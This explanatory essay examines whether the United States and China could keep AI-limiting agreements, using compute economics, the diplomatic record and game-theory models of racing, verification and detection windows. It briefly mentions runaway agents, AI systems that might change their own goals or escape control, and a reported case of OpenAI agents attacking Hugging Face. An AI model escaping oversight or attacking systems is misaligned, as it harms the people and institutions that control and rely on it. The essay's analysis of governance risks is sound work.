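# Agreements on AI development that rival states would have reason to keep

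## What rivals would agree to limit, and where US-China talks stand

The United States and China, which have the two most capable AI industries, have no binding agreement to limit how they build, test or use advanced AI systems. Both have reasons to want one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and Washington's lead negotiator on the subject, has listed dangers the two could discuss, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But a country that observes a limit while its rival secretly ignores it could permanently lose a lead, and the inspections that would expose cheating might also expose military and commercial secrets. No world authority can force either government to comply, so each must believe that keeping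 the agreement is in its own interest.

### Chips, training and running

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Producing one word requires multiplying and adding a large share of those numbers. An AI chip can do many thousands of these calculations at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips together in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. "Compute" usually means the chips, data centres and electricity together.

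Training sets a model's parameters. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), measures how badly it predicts them, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters without changing them to answer a question or carry out a task. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and inference takes about two.

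Take an invented model that uses 1 trillion parameters for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is 50,000 chips working for about ten weeks. Producing one token with the finished model takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, which a single chip at that speed would get through in a two-hundredth of a second. (In practice a model of this size needs several chips just to hold its parameters, but that is a cabinet and not a campus.)

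A large training run uses a great deal of closely connected hardware for weeks, while the same model can later run on small clusters scattered across many sites. But the distinction between training and running a model is less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software adjusts it towards the ones that worked. Much of the compute in such training is used to run the model.

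American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, printing the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The biggest owners of the chips are American cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which use them or rent them out. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, and its own factories, but these lack ASML's best machines.

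Washington has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. It later eased the rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence and that Chinese firms have ordered few. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling Congress on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips. An agreement based on counting chips would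 therefore start with an incomplete count.

### What an agreement could limit

The most direct target is the training run. A treaty could set a ceiling on the number of operations used in training, say 10²⁶, above which a developer must stop or ask permission. Better methods produce more capability from the same number of operations each year, so the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling for it to remain as strict. Governments could instead limit how many chips each side owns or adds. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, but a cap would also restrict harmless uses, since hospitals and online shops use the same kinds of chips that train dangerous models.

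In automated AI research, AI systems design and test their successors. This worries people because each generation could shorten the wait for the next, until human overseers can no longer follow what is happening. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, told a forum in Hong Kong that this process has already begun, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. A ban would be hard to draft because an AI agent that writes code to speed up training looks, from outside, much like one that writes code for a bank.

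Rules on military use would limit how states use AI without restricting its development, for example by requiring a human decision before an attack. Rules on release could require companies to test a model before releasing it, or forbid them to publish its parameters for anyone to download, a step that nobody can reverse. Anthropic showed this kind of restraint without a treaty in the spring of 2026, when it withheld its model Mythos from the public for fear that hackers would exploit it. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system.

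Chinese advisers at the Hong Kong forum took a similar view. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, rejected the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for, and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. According to DonanımHaber, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports coexist with growth. Neither speaks for Beijing's negotiators. But if the leadership thinks as they do, it would sooner sign rules on testing and incidents than a cap on compute, which could also preserve an American lead in chips.

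### Joining and keeping

An agreement is incentive-compatible when each party does better by joining and keeping it than by refusing or breaking it, given what it expects of the other. Suppose two bakers on one street both want Sundays off. Neither dares to close alone, because customers would go to the other bakery, so they agree to both close.

A baker has reason to join a deal with the baker across the road to close on Sundays if a free Sunday is worth more than the takings of an ordinary Sunday with both shops open. A baker who earns half the week's money on Sundays will decline. Even after agreeing, each baker has a reason to cheat, because whoever opens while the other shop is closed gets the whole street's trade. The risk of being caught deters this, since the other baker lives above the shop, will see the lights at six in the morning, and will open too from the next Sunday on. If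 the bakers couldn't see each other's shops, the deal might not last a month, even if both were glad to make it.

A state has reason to join an agreement only if membership, with all its drawbacks, is better for it than having no agreement. Economists call this the participation condition. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the rules, mainly helps sustain an agreement after states have joined. It can also make them less willing to join, since a state that dislikes inspectors may refuse to sign.

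It is uncertain whether the United States and China would join an agreement to limit AI, or keep one. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". Americans are wary of joining too. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubted China's professed lack of interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do any intellectual task that a human can). The newspaper also cited China's entry to the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity talks, deals that Washington came to regard as bad for American companies. Some Americans worry too that China would not keep an agreement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said many in the American AI community ask whether China's focus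 on practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere".

### The diplomatic record

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden authorised talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, but neither side secured a commitment from the other. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned quickly to export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead describes the agenda as military applications of AI. It also calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

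Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese summary contained similar language. The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, leaving room for AI in early warning, intelligence analysis, and the advice given to a president with minutes to choose. Later accounts often overstate it as a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement provided no way to check compliance, and probably needed none to win agreement, because neither leader appeared to want to hand the decision to a machine. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that the two could agree on a limit that required either side to give up something it wanted.

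Little followed until Mythos's skill at breaking into computer systems alarmed both governments. Officials began to explore an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep models like Mythos from non-state actors, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

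The American side was slower to confirm in writing the May commitment to talk about AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit opens with "strategic stability" and trade, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* observed that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the technology issues. When Beijing announced the dialogue, Washington had confirmed it only through remarks by Trump and Bessent, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

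On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and made a more specific proposal, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Excluding export controls made a small agreement easier to reach, but it also removed the concession that might have persuaded China to accept a larger one.

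Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides had agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue about AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

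The channel is the closest the talks have come to a working mechanism, and the public knows little about it. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported that Bessent said he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents, and that in the same interview he discussed a case in which agents from OpenAI attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Neither government has published a threshold for using the channel, so it is unclear whether an event like that would require a call to Beijing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also have not established who would staff the line or what happens after an alert.

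A commentary account tied to Chinese state television, republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, said the November round would need to settle which events the parties must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one stays silent. The last item is the hard one because a government could break the arrangement by hiding an embarrassing accident, and its partner might never find out. An alert channel without verification works for incidents that the affected side wants the other to know about, such as an escaped agent that might look like a deliberate attack.

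As of 5 December 2026, there is no confirmation that the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the agreed date, and on 24 November Caixin still described the round as due that month. China's commerce ministry counts the September talks in New York as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), whereas the US administration called the November session inaugural.

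The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. If both sides mean it, this goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. China's account was less specific. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", a phrase that could apply to civilian as well as military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, and Washington has not explained how much human involvement would suffice. A commander might approve a whole operation once, or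 might have to confirm every strike. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. With no published rules and no means of checking them, it is hard to say what would count as a violation.

None of these steps limits the size of a training run, the number of chips or the automation of AI research. The two countries are moving further apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned a "technological iron curtain", Gulf News reported. Bessent has argued that the military understanding has nothing to do with this competition. That may be true of a promise about commanders,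 but an agreement about compute could not be kept separate, because it would have to deal with the chips that Washington is withholding.

Britain has proposed a wider forum. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposal covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, beneficial use and independent checks. No step that Washington and Beijing have announced so far includes independent checks. China has said that it wants the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, so countries may also bargain over the forum.

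## When keeping an agreement pays better than breaking it

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a government would keep an agreement. Suppose two states have promised to limit AI development, and each must decide whether to keep the promise without seeing the other's decision. Each state faces four possible results. C is the value of an agreement that both keep, and R is the value of the race that follows if both break it. T, for temptation, is the value of breaking the agreement while the rival keeps it. S, for sucker, is the value of keeping it while the rival breaks it. A self-interested state's choice depends on how these four values rank.

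### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose a week in which both bakers close on Sunday is worth 3 to each of them, and a week in which both open is worth 2. A baker who opens alone gets 4, and one who closes alone gets 1. Opening brings a baker 4 instead of 3 if the other shop is closed, and 2 instead of 1 if it is open. Both therefore open and get 2, though they could have had 3. A game with the order T > C > R > S (here 4 > 3 > 2 > 1) is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other side does.

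Now suppose that the shops share an old gas main, and that baking at either shop on a Sunday risks a fire that would burn down both. On average, the risk lowers each baker's payoff by 1.5 for every Sunday on which anyone bakes. Opening alone now brings 2.5, less than the 3 from a shared day off. If both open, each gets 0.5, and a baker who closes while the other bakes gets −0.5. The order is now C > T > R > S, which makes this a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. A baker who is sure the other will stay closed has no reason to open, but one who expects the other to open should open too, because staying closed would not remove the fire risk.

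Much of the argument about AI agreements is over which of these games the United States and China are playing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable, because a breakout (a secret advance beyond the agreed limits) would be too easy and too tempting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, answers him with a short calculation, in which W is the value of winning, D is the harm from a catastrophe, and p is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither state builds, the value to each is 0. If one state builds alone, its expected value is (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative whenever p is above W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to remove the temptation to build. If the two are equal in size, the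 risk has to be 50%. These thresholds don't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state that builds alone in this model cannot lose to its rival.

In a model from the research organisation RAND, a country that hurries while its rival is careful can end up worse off. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the first country to reach AGI a payoff A and the other a payoff B. If either hurries, both bear an expected loss c. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a careful country facing a hurried one has a smaller chance, x. Hurrying alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings the loss c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and a stag hunt if the loss is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so if c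 is above 2, a country does better to be careful as long as its rival is. If its rival hurries, it does better to hurry too, however large c is, because it bears c either way and hurrying improves its chance of being first.

### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task) is a stag hunt. They take two premises from people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these premises, but argue that anyone who accepts them should be afraid to race.

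If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack the data centres, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Security good enough to stop Chinese spies from copying the work would leave attack as China's main way to stop the project. The project could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved too quickly for others to catch up, and that speed would leave little time to develop methods of control, making loss of control more likely. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people in the United States enough power to overturn the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

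Katzke and Futerman's table of payoffs gives each side 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a race. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. That must be a slip, since holding back would then be the best choice in every case. With the 2 and the 0 swapped, the game is a stag hunt that requires very little trust. A state that puts the chance of the other's restraint at q expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is the better choice if q is above one ninth. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, q has to be above one half. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification can be far from perfect when a race is bad enough, but their argument doesn't establish that mutual restraint is worth anything like 10 on this scale.

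A government could also want to race without accepting premises this strong. It might expect AI to bring large but gradual gains in wealth and military strength. Its rival would then have less reason to start a war, engineers would have more time to keep AI under control, and racing might well be in its interest. It is also doubtful that both governments accept the premises, since the Chinese delegation in Geneva reportedly dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state unaware of superintelligence would have no motive to race for it. But that state could still build it while pursuing ordinary advantages.

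Another difficulty is that the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe mostly lower R, the value of a race that both sides have joined, whereas a stag hunt requires T, the value of breaking the agreement alone, to be below C. A state that cheats in secret is in less danger of attack until it is noticed, and with no competitor close behind, it can spend more time on safety. Its leaders may not mind the concentration of power, since they would hold it. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see the data centres, so such a large project could not stay secret. If they are right, cheating is less tempting, but the agreement then relies on detection, and their suggestion that it would need little enforcement seems too optimistic.

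### Putting numbers on the temptation

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers a formula that takes detection into account. The report is about flexHEGs, proposed tamper-resistant processors that would be paired with AI chips, report on their use and be able to block forbidden work, but the model in its appendix fits any agreement between two rivals. An agreement that both sides keep has a value of 1. U(W) is the value of winning a race on that scale, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race after being the first to break the agreement. Defeat and catastrophe both count as 0, and once one side detects cheating, both race.

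For a state that breaks the agreement first, the expected value is U(W) × (1 − p) × P(W|D), where P(W|D) is its chance of winning if it defects. Keeping the agreement is stable as long as this value is below 1. With U(W) = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the value is 1.35 × P(W|D), so keeping the agreement is better if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 74%. If inspectors catch violations at once, two equal rivals start the race level and P(W|D) is close to 50%, but it rises the longer a violation goes undetected.

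Aarne and Petrie base p on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They doubled this because the survey question allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate. Their figure for U(W) is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put it somewhere between 2 and 10, and a state that cared only about holding on to what it has would put it near 1. The choice matters a great deal. Working through the formula for other values gives the highest P(W|D) at which keeping still pays:

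| Value of winning, U(W) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In the bottom row every limit is below 0.5, so a state that valued winning three times as much as the agreement would break it even if its equally strong rival found out the same day. At p = 0.1, the same is true whenever U(W) is above about 2.2, and no improvement in inspection would then make the state keep the agreement.

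If p, the risk of catastrophe, is high enough, breaking the agreement is never the better choice. To find the threshold, suppose the cheat is certain to win, so that P(W|D) = 1. Breaking the agreement then yields U(W) × (1 − p), which is less than the 1 from keeping it when p is above 1 − 1/U(W). If U(W) = 1.5, the threshold is one third. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print the threshold as 1/U(W). If U(W) = 4, their formula would make an agreement safe at any p above 0.25, but at p = 0.3 a state certain to win would still get 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from breaking it. The correct threshold in this case is 0.75.

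In the model, the same two states can be in either game, depending on how quickly cheating is detected. Keep U(W) at 1.5 and p at 0.1, and suppose that slow detection gives the first to break the agreement an 80% chance of winning. Breaking alone is then worth 1.08, mutual keeping 1, a race from level positions 0.675, and keeping while the other breaks 0.27, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If faster detection cuts the 80% to 70%, breaking alone is worth only 0.945 and the game becomes a stag hunt, but each state would still need to be about 83% sure that the other was keeping the agreement. If the chance of winning falls to 60%, the required confidence falls to about 42%. Faster detection therefore reduces both the temptation to cheat and the trust each side needs.

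A state's chance of winning if it defects, P(W|D), also depends on the kind of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, inspectors can detect violations but the hardware does not prevent them. The rival can respond quickly, which lowers P(W|D). But both sides still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could set off a very fast and dangerous race. In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules. A state that secretly found a way around them would be competing against a rival whose chips were still restricted, so P(W|D) could be much higher.

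### Joining from in front

The same calculation applies to the decision to sign. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 80% chance of winning without an agreement. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that country, and an agreement that preserves a rough balance of power is worth 1, so it refuses to sign. Aarne and Petrie write that joining may still make sense for such a leader at plausible values, but it does not at the values in their own example.

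The leader would prefer the agreement if it thought the race more dangerous. With an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.2 × (1 − p), which drops below 1 once p exceeds about 0.17. Otherwise, the laggard can offer concessions that raise the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08. It has good reason to, because racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the laggard. If the leader gains about as much from a concession as the laggard loses, many possible deals would leave both better off than racing. But the concessions have to continue, because a leader that had already received them all would again be comparing 1.08 from racing with 1 from keeping the agreement.

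### When defeat is not the end

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Suppose defeat is worth half as much as the agreement. With U(W) = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.61, because a cheat who loses the race now gets something. The value of racing to the leader rises from 1.08 to 1.17, so the laggard has to offer more. The level of p above which breaking the agreement never pays stays at one third, because it is calculated by assuming that the cheat is sure to win.

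Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, value defeat and catastrophe separately. They assume that a country which races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and ask how bad that would have to be, relative to the value of a safe win, for pausing to make sense. One of their cases has equal rivals, a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty about who is likely to win. By their formulas, if catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a country does better to pause when its rival pauses. Above about 8.9 times, it does better to pause even if its rival races. Between those thresholds the two are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

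Unequal rivals can face a situation that the simpler models leave out. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and both consider catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, while the laggard does best to race, because hurrying is its only real hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that the laggard is more careful when hostility is moderate or its own abilities are limited, using a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

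Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to be the reluctant party, while Roussel and colleagues expect it to be the laggard, because the agreements they consider affect the lead differently. Aarne and Petrie's agreement removes the prize for getting there first. An agreement that evens out positions like this gives the leader a reason to stay out. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, countries that pause still develop AI slowly and safely, and the leader will probably get there first anyway. An agreement that freezes positions in this way suits the leader and gives the country behind a reason to cheat. If Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap, this may be part of the reason.

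### Playing more than once

Because the bakers choose every week, they can have reason to keep the deal even without the gas main. Suppose each plans to close on Sundays until the other opens, and to open every Sunday after that, a plan game theorists call a grim trigger. A baker who keeps the deal gets C every week. One who cheats gets T once and R every week afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a baker puts on next week compared with this week. Keeping the deal is then worth C/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). A baker has no reason to cheat if δ is at least (T − C)/(T − R), which is one half with the original values of T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2.

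The threat of retaliation works only if the other side will still be able to carry it out. If one Sunday's takings were enough for a baker to buy the whole street, the other baker's threat to open every Sunday from then on would not deter cheating. A lead in AI that a rival could never close would also make the threat ineffective. In the formula, R stands for what the cheat receives after being caught. As R approaches C, the required δ approaches 1, and if a permanent victory makes R larger than C, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the agreement.

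Abraham and colleagues build such an ending into a second version of their model, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. Suppose, as before, that hurrying alone gains 2, and that the shared cost is 1, too low to remove the temptation in a single round. Suppose also that in each round before AGI arrives, compared with what it would earn if both hurried, a country earns 0.2 more if both are patient and 0.3 more if it hurries alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that breaks a grim-trigger agreement gains 0.47 and gives up 2.8, so it does better to keep the agreement. If the chance is 70%, it gains 1.49 and gives up about 1.09, so it breaks the agreement. Abraham and colleagues hold this chance constant, but it would probably rise as the technology matured. Repeated dealings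 would then do least to restrain the two countries when they were closest to AGI.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result using a model in which nobody ever wins outright. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At middling levels both racing and a safe pace are stable, and at high levels constant racing is no longer stable. Up to a certain level of risk, a grim trigger can sustain the safe pace exactly when that pace is worth more to each company than racing for ever. The safe pace is easier to sustain when the companies are patient and harder when they hide new capabilities from each other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results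 might also apply to the United States and China. But the model doesn't include an irreversible defeat, which may be a state's greatest fear.

### Not knowing how strong the rival is

Governments rarely know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that better information can intensify a race rather than calm it. In its model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each has some level of research ability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. If the winner has skimped on safety, both may suffer a disaster. The paper compares what happens when neither state knows even its own ability, when each knows only its own, and when each knows both.

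A race in which neither state knows its own or its rival's strength is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own, because states that cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would help are reluctant to do it. If each can also see the other's strength, states that are far apart take fewer risks, since the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little fear of losing, but states that are close cut safety to get in front. Open information therefore makes the race safer when luck plays a large part in who wins, but can make it more dangerous when the slightly stronger state almost always wins, especially between bitter enemies.

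Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed openly that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and the Americans rushed a satellite of their own into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The last case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that know they are far behind mostly do not try to catch up. Because these cases were chosen to fit a theory, they cannot show which effect usually dominates, but they do show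 that a false belief about a rival can be as dangerous as a true one.

Inspections have a possible drawback, because inspectors who check compliance may also learn how capable the other side is. While the agreement holds, that may be harmless or even reassuring. But if the agreement collapses, two states that have just learned they are almost equally capable may race harder than they would have without knowing this.

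### States that disagree about catastrophe

Most of these models assume that both sides see the danger in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work. The formula from Aarne and Petrie illustrates what can happen when beliefs differ. If U(W) is 1.5 for both states and P(W|D) is 0.75, a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% expects about 0.79 from breaking the agreement and wants to keep it. A state that puts the risk at 2% expects 1.10 and wants to break it. The worried state may then break it too. If it expects the other to cheat, racing from level positions is worth 0.53 to it, against 0.26 for waiting to be overtaken. It might hold back alone only if it considered catastrophe much worse than defeat.

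Neither state can easily tell what the other really believes, which is also a problem. A country that is behind has a reason to sound alarmed, because it wants the leader to slow down, and a country that is ahead might play down the danger to justify continuing. Speeches about human control are therefore weak evidence of how a government would weigh a real chance to win.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a related kind of mistrust. Each of two companies would stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With low trust, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may both stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two companies that are both willing to stop almost always do. A state that sees no danger in a race would look to its rival much like the type that never stops. Faster detection has a mixed effect, because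 each side also loses less by waiting to see the other stop first.

Two states can still keep an agreement if they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. With U(W) at 1.5, a state that considered catastrophe impossible would expect a utility of 1.5 × P(W|D) from breaking the agreement, so it would keep the agreement as long as its chance of winning after a breakout was below two thirds.

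## How soon a breakout must be detected

A state that breaks an agreement gains only if it gets far enough ahead before its rival reacts. To deter a breakout, inspectors therefore need a good enough chance, not a certainty, of detecting it in time for the rival to respond.

Game theorists have studied such problems since the early 1960s, when one of the first models dealt with policing a nuclear test ban. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would gain by breaking a rule and can choose when to break it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) solves a small case that could describe a nuclear plant. The plant's operator can start stealing material at the beginning of any quarter. A full check at the end of the year always exposes the theft, and the inspector can also make one surprise visit, at the end of the first, second or third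 quarter. The operator gains a fixed amount for each quarter that the theft goes undetected and incurs a fixed penalty when it is detected.

With no surprise visit, a theft that starts in January runs for four quarters, so only a penalty larger than four quarters' gain would deter it. Suppose instead that the inspector makes one surprise visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, with chances of one third, one half and one sixth. A theft then lasts at most 11/6 quarters on average before discovery, so a penalty worth two quarters' gain is enough, even though a theft could still go unnoticed for months. Committing to the odds in advance also helps the inspector. Von Stengel showed in *Recursive inspection games* (2016) that a party facing such a commitment obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, but sometimes cheats if the inspector has made no commitment.

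In other inspection games, detecting a violation is useful only before a deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs, bases its deadlines on how long it takes to make the material into the metal parts of a weapon. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, this ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. The equivalent for AI is the response window, the time a state has to detect a breakout and respond before the lead is lost.

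The IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its inspections "essentially non-quantifiable", but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives figures for that effect in the case of a pause in AI development.

### The least monitoring that deters

In Gan's example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop work on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each then decides in secret whether to comply. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control over the technology another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets away with a breakout. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These inputs give the four values that define the game:

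| Result for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not answer in time (T) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The results show how the parts of an agreement depend on each other, but the resulting dates are not forecasts.

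Suppose one country starts a breakout. If inspectors detect it within the response window, the rival restarts its own programme, because racing is worth more to it than waiting, and the cheat gets 1.0. If they don't detect it in time, the cheat gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement would have brought 2.5, so the cheat risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is no better than 2.5 once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

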